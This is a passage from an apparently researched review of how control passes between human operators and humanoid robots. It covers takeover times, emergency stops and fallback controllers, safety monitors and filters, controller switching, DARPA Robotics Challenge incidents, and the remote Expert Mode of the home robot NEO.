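The number of robots a person can look after depends on the kind of help the person gives. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle drives itself and a person contributes to its decisions. Remote driving requires continuous monitoring, so an operator who is moving one humanoid's arms can't properly supervise four others, while one who answers occasional questions might.

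Colley and colleagues tested the easier kind of help. Their 23 participants had two minutes to guide one to four simulated cars through road works by drawing a route, placing points or choosing from suggested paths. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but all the requests for help arrived at once. Participants could handle several requests, though their performance suffered. The researchers stopped at four cars because pilot tests showed that four was already "highly demanding". They did not include network delay.

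In practice, requests from different robots may overlap or not. If each of N robots needs the operator for a share p of the time, and their needs are independent, the chance that at least one other robot needs help when a given robot asks is

1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)

If each robot needs help 10% of the time, an operator supervising four robots will already be busy when about 27% of requests arrive, close to the one in four assumed in the earlier hospital example. The figure rises to 34% with five robots and 61% with ten. In practice, requests may also cluster, as when a fire alarm fills every corridor with people and all the robots could request help in the same minute.

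### A fall takes about a second

An operator is too slow to balance a humanoid, and the pendulum model described earlier shows by how much. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the model's time constant b is about 0.3 seconds. If the robot starts at rest with its centre of mass a distance x₀ from the point of support, and nothing corrects this lean, it grows as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/b)

A lean of 2 centimetres grows to 3 centimetres after 0.3 seconds, 7.5 after 0.6 and 20 after 0.9. By then, the centre of mass is normally well past the edge of the foot, and only a large, quick step could prevent a fall.

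The shortest average takeover time in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds. If an operator took over that quickly and the network added a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot would already be leaning by about 14 centimetres when the first command arrived. At the overall average of 2.72 seconds, the robot would already have fallen.

Detecting the lean earlier adds little time, because the lean grows nearly exponentially. The time to reach 20 centimetres is 0.3 × arccosh(20/x₀) seconds, where x₀ is the starting lean in centimetres. It is 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5 millimetres and 1.8 seconds from 1 millimetre. To leave 2.7 seconds for an average takeover, a monitor would have to detect a lean of about a twentieth of a millimetre.

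A working balance controller can easily correct a 2-centimetre lean, so these times apply when the controller has failed or the robot has had a push it can't absorb. Bainbridge had already concluded that an industrial process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

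The same comparison of times can be made for other hazards.

| Hazard | Time available | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot picks up the wrong object | Often minutes, if it hasn't used the object yet | Operator |
| An instruction is unclear | As long as the robot can stand securely | Operator |
| Something blocks the route | As long as needed, once the robot has stopped | Operator |
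| The robot loses its balance | About 0.9 seconds from a 2-centimetre lean | Robot |
| A person steps 30 centimetres in front of a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second | 0.6 seconds | Robot |
| A cup slips from the robot's hand | 0.45 seconds to fall one metre | Robot |

The hazards left to the operator are mostly errors of judgement, and those left to the robot are mostly physical. Whether an operator can step in in time also depends on what the robot is doing. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 2.7 metres during an average takeover, so an operator can help with a blocked route only if the robot has stopped by itself. A robot that has picked up the wrong medicine can wait in the corridor for the operator's answer, but it can't wait once it has started giving the medicine to a patient.

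### Making takeovers workable

Supporters of switching can reply that a good system would not surprise its operator. It could signal early that it needs help, pause before handing over, rely on practised operators, and show them clearly who is in control. The evidence for these measures varies.

Early warning has the most experimental support. Liang and colleagues divide the warning time a driver needs into the takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the hazard afterward. Across ten experiments they examined, the recommended warning time averaged nearly 9 seconds, 6 seconds longer than the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study that tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the chosen limit. However, drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that an unnecessarily long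 warning time makes outcomes worse.

Robots have difficulty detecting problems early enough to give a person time to take over. The monitor that Ahmed and colleagues tested on a real robot arm typically raised its alarm two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, much less than the 9 seconds recommended for drivers. A robot could realistically give 9 seconds' warning of a crowd visible at the end of a corridor, but not yet of a bad grip.

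Pausing first avoids this problem by removing most of the time pressure. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a sequence in which the vehicle asks for help and the operator assesses the situation, then takes over only once the vehicle is in a safe state. Colley and colleagues cite an argument that remote takeovers within seconds are unsafe at high speed and should happen only below about 10 miles per hour or after the vehicle has pulled over. These are judgements about design, not results from trials comparing takeovers of moving and stationary machines. They are convincing for cars but less convincing for a humanoid in mid-stride.

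The evidence for practice is better. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, although this may be partly because they knew what to expect. In Las Vegas, trainees had problems most often in their first 200 kilometres, including late braking and impatience with other road users. The safety driver then intervened significantly less often. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular simulator training. She also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to practise solving problems as well as following procedures. Operators may need more training the more reliable their system is, because they get less practice at work.

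Clear displays probably help, but getting a person's attention is different from explaining the situation. People respond faster to sounds and vibrations than to a visual signal alone. Alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond faster on average, though they may still have helped them choose the right response. To reduce mode confusion, the display must also keep showing who is in control after the alert has ended. The two-armed system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study with 33 participants, does this with touch cues in the operator's handles while the robot is assisting. A humanoid could use similar cues, such as a vibration in the operator's glove whenever the software is moving the corresponding hand.

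Most participants in the tunnel study, especially the novices, also wanted the robot to ask explicitly for help. Experienced participants were more willing to step in without being asked, so a robot that asks would help beginners most but should still let experts interrupt it.

### From the driver's seat to a humanoid

All these takeover times come from vehicles, and there are reasons to expect longer ones for humanoids. Drivers resume a skill they have used for years, with a steering wheel and pedals in familiar positions. A humanoid's operator may have to put on a headset, move their arms to match the robot's and work out what it is holding before making a useful movement. The operator is also not in danger, which may make them less anxious but gives them less reason to stay alert.

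Like the maze trials, driving experiments keep people more prepared than a normal shift would. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver faced nine takeovers in a simulator, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the car started driving itself. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 participants a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. These designs are reasonable for comparing warnings, but they can't show how someone would respond after six uneventful hours.

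Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants named reduced situation awareness as a challenge and wanted proof that operators can intervene effectively when needed. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in driving would not prove this for operators of a humanoid on a hospital ward.

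The driving results may be too pessimistic for humanoids in one respect. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, and stopping in its lane can cause a crash. Slow takeovers matter less for a humanoid that is already standing securely. How much less depends on how reliably the robot can get into that position from whatever it was doing when the trouble began.

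## Laboratory tests of stopping and falling back on humanoid robots

The emergency stop on an industrial arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, and the arm comes to rest. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. Traditional safety engineering treats a machine without power as harmless, which doesn't work for a humanoid because it is safe only while its balance software keeps running. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap".

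An emergency stop on a humanoid switches control to a fallback controller, a simple, pre-tested program that brings the robot to a minimum-risk condition, such as standing still with both feet planted. A person may press the button, but software then controls the robot. Whereas an emergency stop ends a fixed arm's autonomy, it raises the level of autonomy on a teleoperated humanoid.

### A stop that depends on balance

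Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety stop for a Unitree G1 that moved one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone stepping through, guarded the open side of the cell. When something broke a beam or someone pressed the emergency button, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to stop and stay standing. The robot also stopped if the wireless link failed, and it could not move again until a person reset the system.

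Established methods can estimate how often most of this chain would fail. In a similar reference system, the button and safety controller together would fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. Ding and colleagues could not estimate this rate for the last link, the robot's own reaction, because it depends on a balance program running on an ordinary onboard computer. Cutting the power stops a robot arm even if its software has crashed, but a humanoid's stop relies on motors, sensors and often a computer whose failure may be the reason someone pressed the button.

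A standing halt also takes time and space. In the pendulum model, a robot comes to rest only if it puts a foot near the point ξ = x + bẋ. For a robot walking at 1 metre per second with b = 0.3 seconds, that point is 30 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. If the stop command arrives as the body passes over the standing foot, and the other foot cannot land for 0.2 seconds, ξ will be nearly 60 centimetres ahead of the standing foot by the time the other foot lands. The robot has to take one step of that length or several shorter ones, and anyone standing closer than that is in its way.

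### From which states can a robot stop?

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, built a runtime monitor that estimates whether a stop would succeed if it began at that moment. They define a value for every state x of the robot:

V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state x reaches the minimum-risk condition within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way

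A designer then chooses a threshold α, and the safe-stoppable set contains every state where V(x) is at least α. If α is 0.95, at least 95% of stops begun from any state in the set should succeed. V depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller enlarges the set even if the robot and its task stay the same.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a body with 29 motorised joints, and measuring it on hardware would mean letting the robot fall repeatedly, so Sun and colleagues used a simulator. Their simulated G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They recorded the robot's state at many moments, restarted the simulator from each one, ran the fallback controller and noted whether the robot reached its standing pose without incident. A neural network trained on enough of these results can estimate the probability that a stop will succeed.

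Most moments in a routine task are easy to classify, so most evenly spaced samples are wasted. Sun and colleagues trained a network on three runs of the task, then added three new runs in each round. Each time, they found where the network made its largest errors, sampled those stretches densely and the rest sparsely, and retrained it.

The monitor's most dangerous mistake is to pass a state as safe when a stop from that state would fail. The table gives the share of unsafe states that the monitor passed as safe and the share of safe states that it flagged as unsafe.

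| Source of the states and sampling method | Runs of the task | Labelled states | False-safe rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, concentrated | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, even | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation, even | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real G1, concentrated | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real G1, even | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| Real G1, even | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

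Concentrated sampling used about 40% fewer labels than even sampling and nearly matched its results. It is unclear how much the concentration itself helped, because when the number of labels was the same, the evenly sampled monitor was also trained on fewer runs of the task. The greater variety of runs may have helped on its own. A fair test would spread about 7,300 samples evenly over all 54 runs.

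### What the trials on the G1 measured

The results on the real G1 come from five runs left out of the monitor's training data. The robot carried out the task in these runs, but the stops were simulated from the recorded states. The trials therefore show that the monitor's output matches the simulator's results fairly well in real situations, but not how often a real G1 would complete the stop.

About 35% of the simulated stops failed when they started from states sampled evenly from the real robot. Most failures in the task were collisions rather than falls. While the robot stood still to reach for the object or put it down, the fallback controller, which has no information about the surroundings, moved an arm into something. Moving to a minimum-risk condition can therefore be dangerous even when the condition itself is safe.

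Sun and colleagues propose two uses for the monitor. In passive use, it indicates whether a stop would work, which could prevent a premature stop. If 35% of the test states were unsafe, about 4% of the states that the monitor classified as safe would still have led to a failed stop. Waiting for the monitor to indicate that a stop is safe would prevent most failures, but the robot would keep moving near whoever had pressed the stop button.

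In proactive use, the monitor itself starts the fallback controller when its estimate of V falls below α. This makes sense if V declines gradually, as it might when a robot begins to lose its balance, but it suits the conveyor task poorly. Sun and colleagues report that outcomes in that task were nearly deterministic, so V drops from almost 1 to almost 0 as the hand enters the cart. The monitor would therefore trigger a stop just after stopping had become unsafe, every time the robot reached for an object. It would be better to withdraw the arm before stopping. Sun and colleagues suggest such a recovery stage but did not build one, and they left the switching logic to future work.

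The false-safe rate also depended on the floor, rising from 11.2% to 25.3% when the simulated floor had more grip than usual. The robot's feet would normally have slipped a little during a sudden stop, but with the extra grip they stayed in place and the robot tipped over their edges. A monitor trained on a polished corridor could therefore underestimate the risk of a fall on rubber matting.

Designers can make the monitor stricter, but on a simulated test set, the strictest setting reduced the false-safe rate to 0.6% while flagging 38% of safe states as unsafe. Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states meets SIL 2, a grade of reliability in industrial safety. Their claim is too generous, because the figure measures agreement with a simulator, and the best result with states from the real robot was 94.1%. Three of the monitor's developers also co-wrote the Siemens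 paper, which describes the output as a probabilistic confidence and not a certifiable guarantee.

The monitor's scores are also poorly calibrated as probabilities. Moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.57 raised the false-safe rate from 0.6% to 18.5%, so many states score within a narrow band even though their true outcomes are nearly certain. A small drift in the scores could therefore invalidate a carefully chosen threshold. The monitor covers only one known task in one place, with one fallback controller. A hospital robot would need new simulated stops for each ward and job, or a monitor that generalises much better.

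### When software limits the operator

A fallback controller takes over the robot's whole body, whereas the filter in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* only corrects the operator's commands. Before work begins, the filter uses the G1's head camera to build a simple model of the scene that represents the neighbouring switch and the walls as boxes. The operator chooses a target switch, which the filter leaves out of the model so that the tool can touch it.

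About 50 times a second, the filter compares the operator's command with this model. Let u_op be the arm-joint speeds the operator is asking for, and h the distance from the tool to a box, minus a margin of 5 centimetres. The filter sends the speeds u that

minimise |u − u_op|², provided that h shrinks by no more than 35% in one cycle

The filter passes the operator's command unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Suppose the tool is moving straight toward the wrong switch at 0.5 metres per second, or 1 centimetre per cycle. The filter starts to intervene when 35% of h falls below 1 centimetre, with the tool about 7.9 centimetres from the box. It then slows the approach more and more, so that the commanded position never crosses the margin. The operator can still move the tool sideways or back.

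If the operator keeps pushing against the margin, the software takes over the arm, returns it to its starting pose and holds it there until the operator recalibrates and explicitly restarts. The robot limits what the operator can do because its camera and joint sensors measure a gap of a few centimetres better than someone wearing a headset can. In the usual picture of variable autonomy, a person steps in to correct the robot's mistakes.

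The researchers tested the filter in 12 rounds, six at each of two standing positions. In each round the operator worked the target switch and then deliberately steered toward the other one. The operator completed 10 of the 12 target operations, and the tool never touched the wrong switch. Both failures happened when the operator changed targets and the new switch was out of the arm's reach. The real arm lagged slightly behind its commands and crossed the 5-centimetre margin by less than a millimetre.

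In 11 rounds, the deliberate approach triggered the automatic return. In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of the box in the model, where the software could no longer calculate a valid constraint. The designers had set no time limit on a hold, so the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator requested a manual return. Scerri and colleagues' office assistant had the same flaw and waited indefinitely for an answer. Freezing did no harm in the laboratory, but it would be a problem beside live equipment.

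Twelve rounds without a wrong touch are encouraging, but wrong touches could still occur in as many as 22% of rounds, at 95% confidence. The switches carried no current, the robot stood still throughout, and there were no rounds without the filter for comparison.

A simulation did include that comparison. In it, a G1 pressed a guarded button with one finger, and in two cases out of three its inputs contained deliberate errors. Without a filter, the robot pressed the button in all nine runs but touched something forbidden in four, leaving five safe completions. With the full filter, all nine runs were safe. However, the full filter controlled which finger could touch the button and in which direction it could move, and the real robot's version did neither. When the researchers let any part of the hand touch the button, as the real robot's version does, safe completions fell to six of nine.

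Both versions rely on a model of the scene that they do not update during the work, so it would not include a person who leaned in beside the switch. The automatic return also runs outside the filter, so nothing checks its path. The safety of a fallback pose depends on its surroundings, as it did for the arm that swung into the conveyor cart. At one standing position the researchers tried, the arm's starting pose was inside the forbidden margin, so returning to it did not help. They then added a check on the starting pose.

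### Changing controllers in mid-motion

Many learned controllers take the robot's last few moments of motion as part of their input. Just after a switch, the previous controller or operator produced that motion, and it may never have occurred in the new controller's training. The new controller can also command a pose far from the robot's current one, which makes the joints jerk.

Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *RPG*, measured how often this makes a robot fall. They trained separate controllers for jumping, punching, swinging a sword and kicking, then switched abruptly between them, 20 times for each of the 16 combinations. With ordinary controllers, the robot completed the change without falling in 39% of trials on average. It succeeded in only 15% of trials that started from a jump, and in 5% of those that went from a jump to a kick. Changes between punches, which mostly use the upper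 body, succeeded in 60% of trials. When the robot is using its legs for the movement, or has one foot off the ground, the new controller has far fewer ways to keep it upright.

To address this, Xin and colleagues trained the controllers to handle interruptions. They cut motions short at random moments and made another controller continue from whatever position the robot was in. They also skipped ahead in the reference motions to imitate sudden changes of command. Finally, they trained a network to blend the controllers' outputs, with separate weights for the upper and lower body. The average success rate rose to 81%, ranging from 70 to 95%. These trials appear to have been simulated, though the team also ran the method on a real G1.

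Fighting is a harsh test, but an emergency stop also changes the controller abruptly and at an unplanned moment. A fallback controller trained only from a steady stance may perform poorly when it is needed. Even after the special training, about one in five changes of controller ended in a fall, which would be far too many for a robot working among patients.

Engineers can also smooth the join itself. Baek, Kim and Ha (2026), in *BAT*, switch a G1 between a controller that handles the arms and legs separately, which is steadier, and one that moves the whole body together, which is more agile. At each switch, they clear the new controller's record of past motion and start it from the robot's current pose. They then add an offset to its commands that initially cancels the jump and fades away. If the offset e₀ starts at rest, it shrinks as

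e(t) = e₀(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed. Suppose a knee is bent at 40 degrees and the new controller commands 20. The offset begins at 20 degrees, so the knee does not move at first. With k at 10 per second, a value chosen here for illustration, the offset is about 15 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 4 degrees after 0.3.

Smoothing keeps the new controller from fully controlling the joints until the offset has faded. A slow transition is gentle on the motors and on anything the robot is holding, but a robot that is already tipping needs a fast one.

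In simulation, switching between the two controllers completed 85.2% of 650 motion sequences without a fall, compared with 52.2% for the steadier controller alone and 29.2% for the agile one. With unfamiliar motions, the figures were 71.3%, 30.0% and 23.8%. This is unusually direct evidence that switching can prevent falls, although control passed between two programs and the robot handled no objects. Timing was again decisive, as a version that learned from rewards alone when to switch changed controllers more than six times per sequence and completed none. On the real G1, Baek and colleagues repeated each demonstration three times but did not measure a success rate.

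### Taking over a hand that is holding something

When a person takes over control of a robot, any mismatch between their poses can make the robot jerk. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. They tested it on two fixed arms with human-like hands. In 30 takeovers per task, switching directly to the operator's pose often made the robot drop a tool or release a drill's trigger.

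Their solution is to have the robot copy the movements of the operator's hand after the takeover instead of the hand's position. If the operator's fingers have not moved since the takeover, the robot's don't either. This reduced the jump in commanded pose by 99.8% when the robot held a bread clip, and the robot kept its grip in nearly every takeover. With this method, the hospital operator whose arms are hanging down could take over without making the robot drop the tray.

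After the takeover, though, the operator's hand is still in a different position from the robot's. In a test that began after the takeover, people using the new method picked up small parts faster and with fewer failed grasps than with direct copying, but they pressed the drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with direct copying. Li and colleagues attribute the failed trigger presses to slight differences in how finger movements carry over to the robot, which operators had to get used to without a sense of touch.

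A careful takeover of a complete humanoid is slow. *ROVE* (2026), from a team at XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes how people take over a humanoid from a vision-language-action model while the robot puts bread in a toaster or wipes a whiteboard. A supervisor pauses the model when a failure seems likely. A second person, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, matches the robot's posture as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to the second person, and a filter smooths out the remaining difference in posture.

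Despite these preparations, skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back or spent time adjusting before they made progress. The team calls this the adaptation stage. When the team trained the robot to imitate everything the operators did after taking over, it performed worse than before the extra training and often hesitated too. Training that gave more weight to the useful parts of the operators' actions raised its success rate from 45 to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87% with the toaster. Training on takeovers can therefore reduce the need for later ones, a benefit that would not show up in a comparison of single runs.

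The procedure needs two people and a robot that can pause. The team removed the pauses from its recordings and did not report how long the pauses lasted. The team has not yet extended the method to a robot that handles objects while walking, where pausing the arms would leave the legs in mid-stride.

### Falling on purpose

When a fall is unavoidable, the predictor in *SafeFall* switches control of the robot to a controller trained to reduce damage. Training penalised impacts to the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as those to the shins or shoulders, and penalised impacts to the torso, thighs and elbows least. The robot learned to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and flip its hands out of the way. It sometimes turned its waist 180 degrees, which no person could do.

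In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 1,279 newtons with the method, compared with 4,036 when the walking controller kept running. Damping mode, in which the joints only resist motion, is a fairer comparison, and its average was 3,138 newtons. On a real G1, the peak impulse, which measures how hard the robot hits the ground, was 22% lower than in damping mode. The method works only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would not help on stairs, where falls can do the most damage.

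A false alarm could also turn a recoverable stumble into a fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) instead describes a single learned controller that tries to prevent the fall, softens the impact and gets the robot up again, so no program has to detect when a stumble has become a fall.

These methods mainly protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a person can sacrifice an arm to save the head, but a commercial robot with any broken part has to stop work for repairs. Neither the goal of avoiding such damage nor *SafeFall*'s scoring of impacts accounts for people nearby. *SafeFall*'s training would therefore not discourage a robot from throwing out its arms to break its fall, even if it could hit a child standing next to it.

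## What has happened with humanoids in contests, factories and homes

Researchers had much less control at the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the US contest for disaster-response robots, than in a laboratory, where they choose the task and the floor and can repeat a failed trial. In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots, many of them two-legged humanoids, to a fairground in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or uneven ground, and climb stairs.

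According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), three teams completed all eight tasks in one of their two runs. KAIST, from Korea, won in 44 minutes. WFDD's *DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* reported that most teams scored three points or fewer.

### How teams divided the work in 2015

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, deliberately degraded the wireless link between the operators and their robots. A channel of roughly 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes about 83 seconds to arrive, so teams could not count on steering by live video.

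In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts of their runs and compared them with the videos. The leading teams divided the work between operator and software in similar ways. An operator typically marked an object, such as the valve, in the robot's camera images or laser scans. The software often refined the object's position. It then planned the robot's steps, which the operator could correct, and kept the robot balanced. No team teleoperated its robot completely or left it fully autonomous.

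Atkeson and colleagues asked about autonomy partly because some of the Japanese press had blamed a lack of it for Japan's disappointing results. The leading teams used similar amounts of autonomy, so it probably doesn't explain much of the difference between their scores.

Operators wanted to switch quickly between several levels of autonomy, from moving single joints to choosing a whole task. The runner-up, Team IHMC from Florida, used what The Robot Report called a "sliding scale of autonomy". The operator could take control when the robot seemed stuck or when its software predicted a problem. Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue, which came third, used a similar method.

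### Changing the level step by step

The most detailed account of such switching comes from Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks*. Two teams, ViGIR and Hector, ran the same high-level software on different humanoids, an Atlas from Boston Dynamics and a THORMANG from the Korean company Robotis. The software represented each task as a series of steps with possible transitions between them. Designers gave every transition a threshold in advance, and a supervisor could change the robot's current level of autonomy at any time. The software made a transition without asking only if

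threshold of the transition < current level of autonomy

Otherwise it proposed the transition and waited for the supervisor to confirm it. The settings were off, low, high and full. With the level at high, the robot would go from reaching to grasping by itself if that transition's threshold was low, but it would wait if the threshold was high or full.

Under this rule, a transition whose threshold is "full" always needs confirmation, because no level is above full. Designers can therefore require human approval for a dangerous step even when the robot has full autonomy. A hospital could do this for the step where a robot gives medicine to a patient.

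On the first day of the finals, ViGIR's Atlas walked to the door under the program's control, but the program's requests to move the arm kept failing because of a fault in the link between the computer running it and the computers on the robot. This was not the link DARPA had planned to degrade. An operator took over and found that the software's model of the door did not line up with the real door. The operator teleoperated the hand, lost hold of the handle once, and eventually opened the door.

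For the second day, the team moved the program onto the robot's own computers and the supervisor set the level to high. When the program paused for permission to continue, an operator noticed the hand was in the wrong place and corrected it. Romay and colleagues write that the robot would otherwise have missed the handle. Opening the door took 3 minutes 16 seconds, down from 7 minutes 31 seconds, including a reset, on the first day.

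In later laboratory runs, the program and operators together opened a door in 2 minutes 12 seconds, while an operator without the program took 3 minutes 52 seconds. For turning a valve, the times were 2 minutes 19 seconds and 4 minutes 53 seconds. The combined team was about 1.8 times as fast with the door and 2.1 times as fast with the valve, less than the "twice as fast" and "150% faster" given in the paper. Romay and colleagues report only one time per task for each arrangement, and the Atlas could not walk because of a damaged leg sensor. They didn't compare falls or collisions, so these results are about efficiency.

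Their main lesson, which bears more directly on safety, was to have the program follow the same sequence of steps as an operator working by hand, which let a person take over at any point, do a step or two and hand control back. On many other teams, operators found it hard to take over when the automation failed. A shared sequence should help an operator work out what the robot has already done and what comes next, though nobody tested it against a program with a different sequence.

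### Falls, freezes and a crashed car

Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the main problem in the contest, but concluded afterwards that it was the operators. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The robots' successes also depended on their operators, who had practised for months, but the errors show that giving a person control can create a hazard as well as remove one.

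Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast, but many operators made mistakes because they were hurrying. Tartan Rescue's operators wanted a fast time, and their robot CHIMP, which has tracks on its limbs, fell. The operators of WPI-CMU, a second Carnegie Mellon team, concentrated on completing tasks, and their Atlas stayed upright on both days. It finished its first run with only about 30 seconds left of the one-hour limit.

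The WPI-CMU robot also had a runtime monitor for balance. Robots often fall because they push or pull themselves over, for example by pressing too hard on a wall. The balance quantity ξ from the pendulum model depends only on the position and velocity of the centre of mass, so it misses this danger until the robot starts to move. The team's version also included an estimate of outside forces. In the pendulum model, a horizontal force F at the height of the centre of mass has the same effect as moving that centre sideways by

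F z₀ / (m g)

where m is the robot's mass. Suppose a 100-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up pushes on a wall with a force of 100 newtons. The wall pushes back equally hard, which is equivalent to moving the robot's weight about 9 centimetres toward its heels, even though the robot is standing still.

When the corrected value came too close to the edge of the robot's support, the software froze the robot. This happened when the Atlas nearly pushed itself over with the drill, and the freeze gave the operator time to return it to a stable position. Atkeson and colleagues report that the monitor saved the robot from several falls in practice and in the finals.

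That is unusually direct field evidence that changing control can prevent a humanoid from falling. The software reacted first and the person then had time to think, as recommended in the research on takeovers. However, the team evaluated its own system and had no comparison without the monitor. The method is also harder to use while a robot is walking, because ξ then varies a lot even when nothing is wrong.

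The consequences of a lost connection depended on what the robot was doing. WPI-CMU's Atlas lost its link for at least six minutes while standing in front of the stairs, in an area that should have had full communications. It lost time but stayed upright. CHIMP apparently lost its link while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues believe CHIMP's software could easily have stopped the car, or even driven the whole course. Their own team, WPI-CMU, could also have programmed its Atlas to continue alone after an unexpected loss of communications, but had not.

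Two other falls show how little a remote operator may notice. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, IHMC's operators celebrated the end of their second run by starting a scripted victory walk. Their Atlas had a damaged hip and lurched to one side, but the operators were in a garage and couldn't hear the crowd shouting. When Team THOR's robot fell and its cameras ended up pointing at the sky, its operator, who could see only what the robot sensed, remarked that he could see the sun.

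| Incident in 2015 | Who or what was in control | Could a switch have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| WPI-CMU's Atlas nearly pushes itself over with a drill | Operator supervised; software balanced | Yes. Software froze the robot and the operator recovered it |
| CHIMP crashes the car after losing its link | Apparently dependent on the operator | Probably, if software had stopped the car |
| IHMC's Atlas falls on the stairs, partly because of a software bug | Software walked and balanced, with an operator supervising | Only if a separate program without the bug had taken over in time |
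| AIST-NEDO's robot misjudges the ground level by 4 centimetres and falls | Not reported | Possibly, if an operator had checked the measurement before the step |
| IHMC's Atlas falls during its victory walk | Operators started a scripted movement | Possibly, if software had refused the command because of the damaged hip |
| Team THOR's robot falls after turning the valve | Not reported in detail | Unknown |

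In most of these cases, the useful switch would have been to software, or to a person before the robot moved. A last-second rescue by an operator would not have been the useful switch in any of them. The incidents were falls and a crash on a contest course, so they are only indirect evidence about injuries to bystanders. But no two-legged robot that fell in the finals got up by itself, and a robot stuck on the floor of a hospital corridor would be a serious problem even if it hadn't fallen on anyone.

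### NEO's Expert Mode

1X Technologies has built switching between autonomy and remote guidance into NEO, a humanoid for private homes. The robot weighs 30 kilograms and costs at least $20,000, or around $500 a month to rent. According to the company's product page, *NEO*, it works autonomously by default. If it doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book an "Expert Mode" session, in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely.

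Expert Mode is human-initiative switching arranged in advance, because the owner's booking triggers the change of level. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the operators wear virtual-reality headsets and that the owner can list the harder tasks for them to do. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the operator works from the company's headquarters in California and sees and hears through NEO's cameras and microphones during a session.

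Owners will give consent through an app. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that they can set the hours when operators may take control and mark rooms the robot may not enter under remote control. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. But the owner's consent doesn't cover everyone in the home. A visitor or a child may not know that an operator is watching, and someone would have to tell the system whose face to blur.

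Remote access also brings a security risk. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the possibility of an intruder using a hijacked robot to ransack a home. A software fallback that works offline would be less exposed to that risk than a system that depends on remote operators.

Privacy protections can conflict with safety. Suppose NEO is working autonomously at 3 p.m., gets stuck in a bathroom doorway and blocks someone's way out. If the next Expert Mode session is at 6 p.m. and the bathroom is off limits to operators, the expert can't help. An emergency exception would solve this, but it would also let a stranger look into a private room whenever the software flagged an emergency. The robot could instead move aside and sit down by itself, which would be less intrusive.

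The more basic problem is that emergencies can't be scheduled. Expert Mode lets NEO finish chores it hasn't learned, and recordings of an operator doing a chore can be used to train the robot's model to do it. Ynetnews quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that without customers' data the company "can't improve the product". TechRadar notes that customers can opt out of contributing data.

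This could improve safety indirectly by reducing the need for later takeovers, as XPENG's results suggest. But to get useful data, people choose sessions with chores the robot can't do, whereas a safety system has to respond to danger during any chore, even one the robot usually does well.

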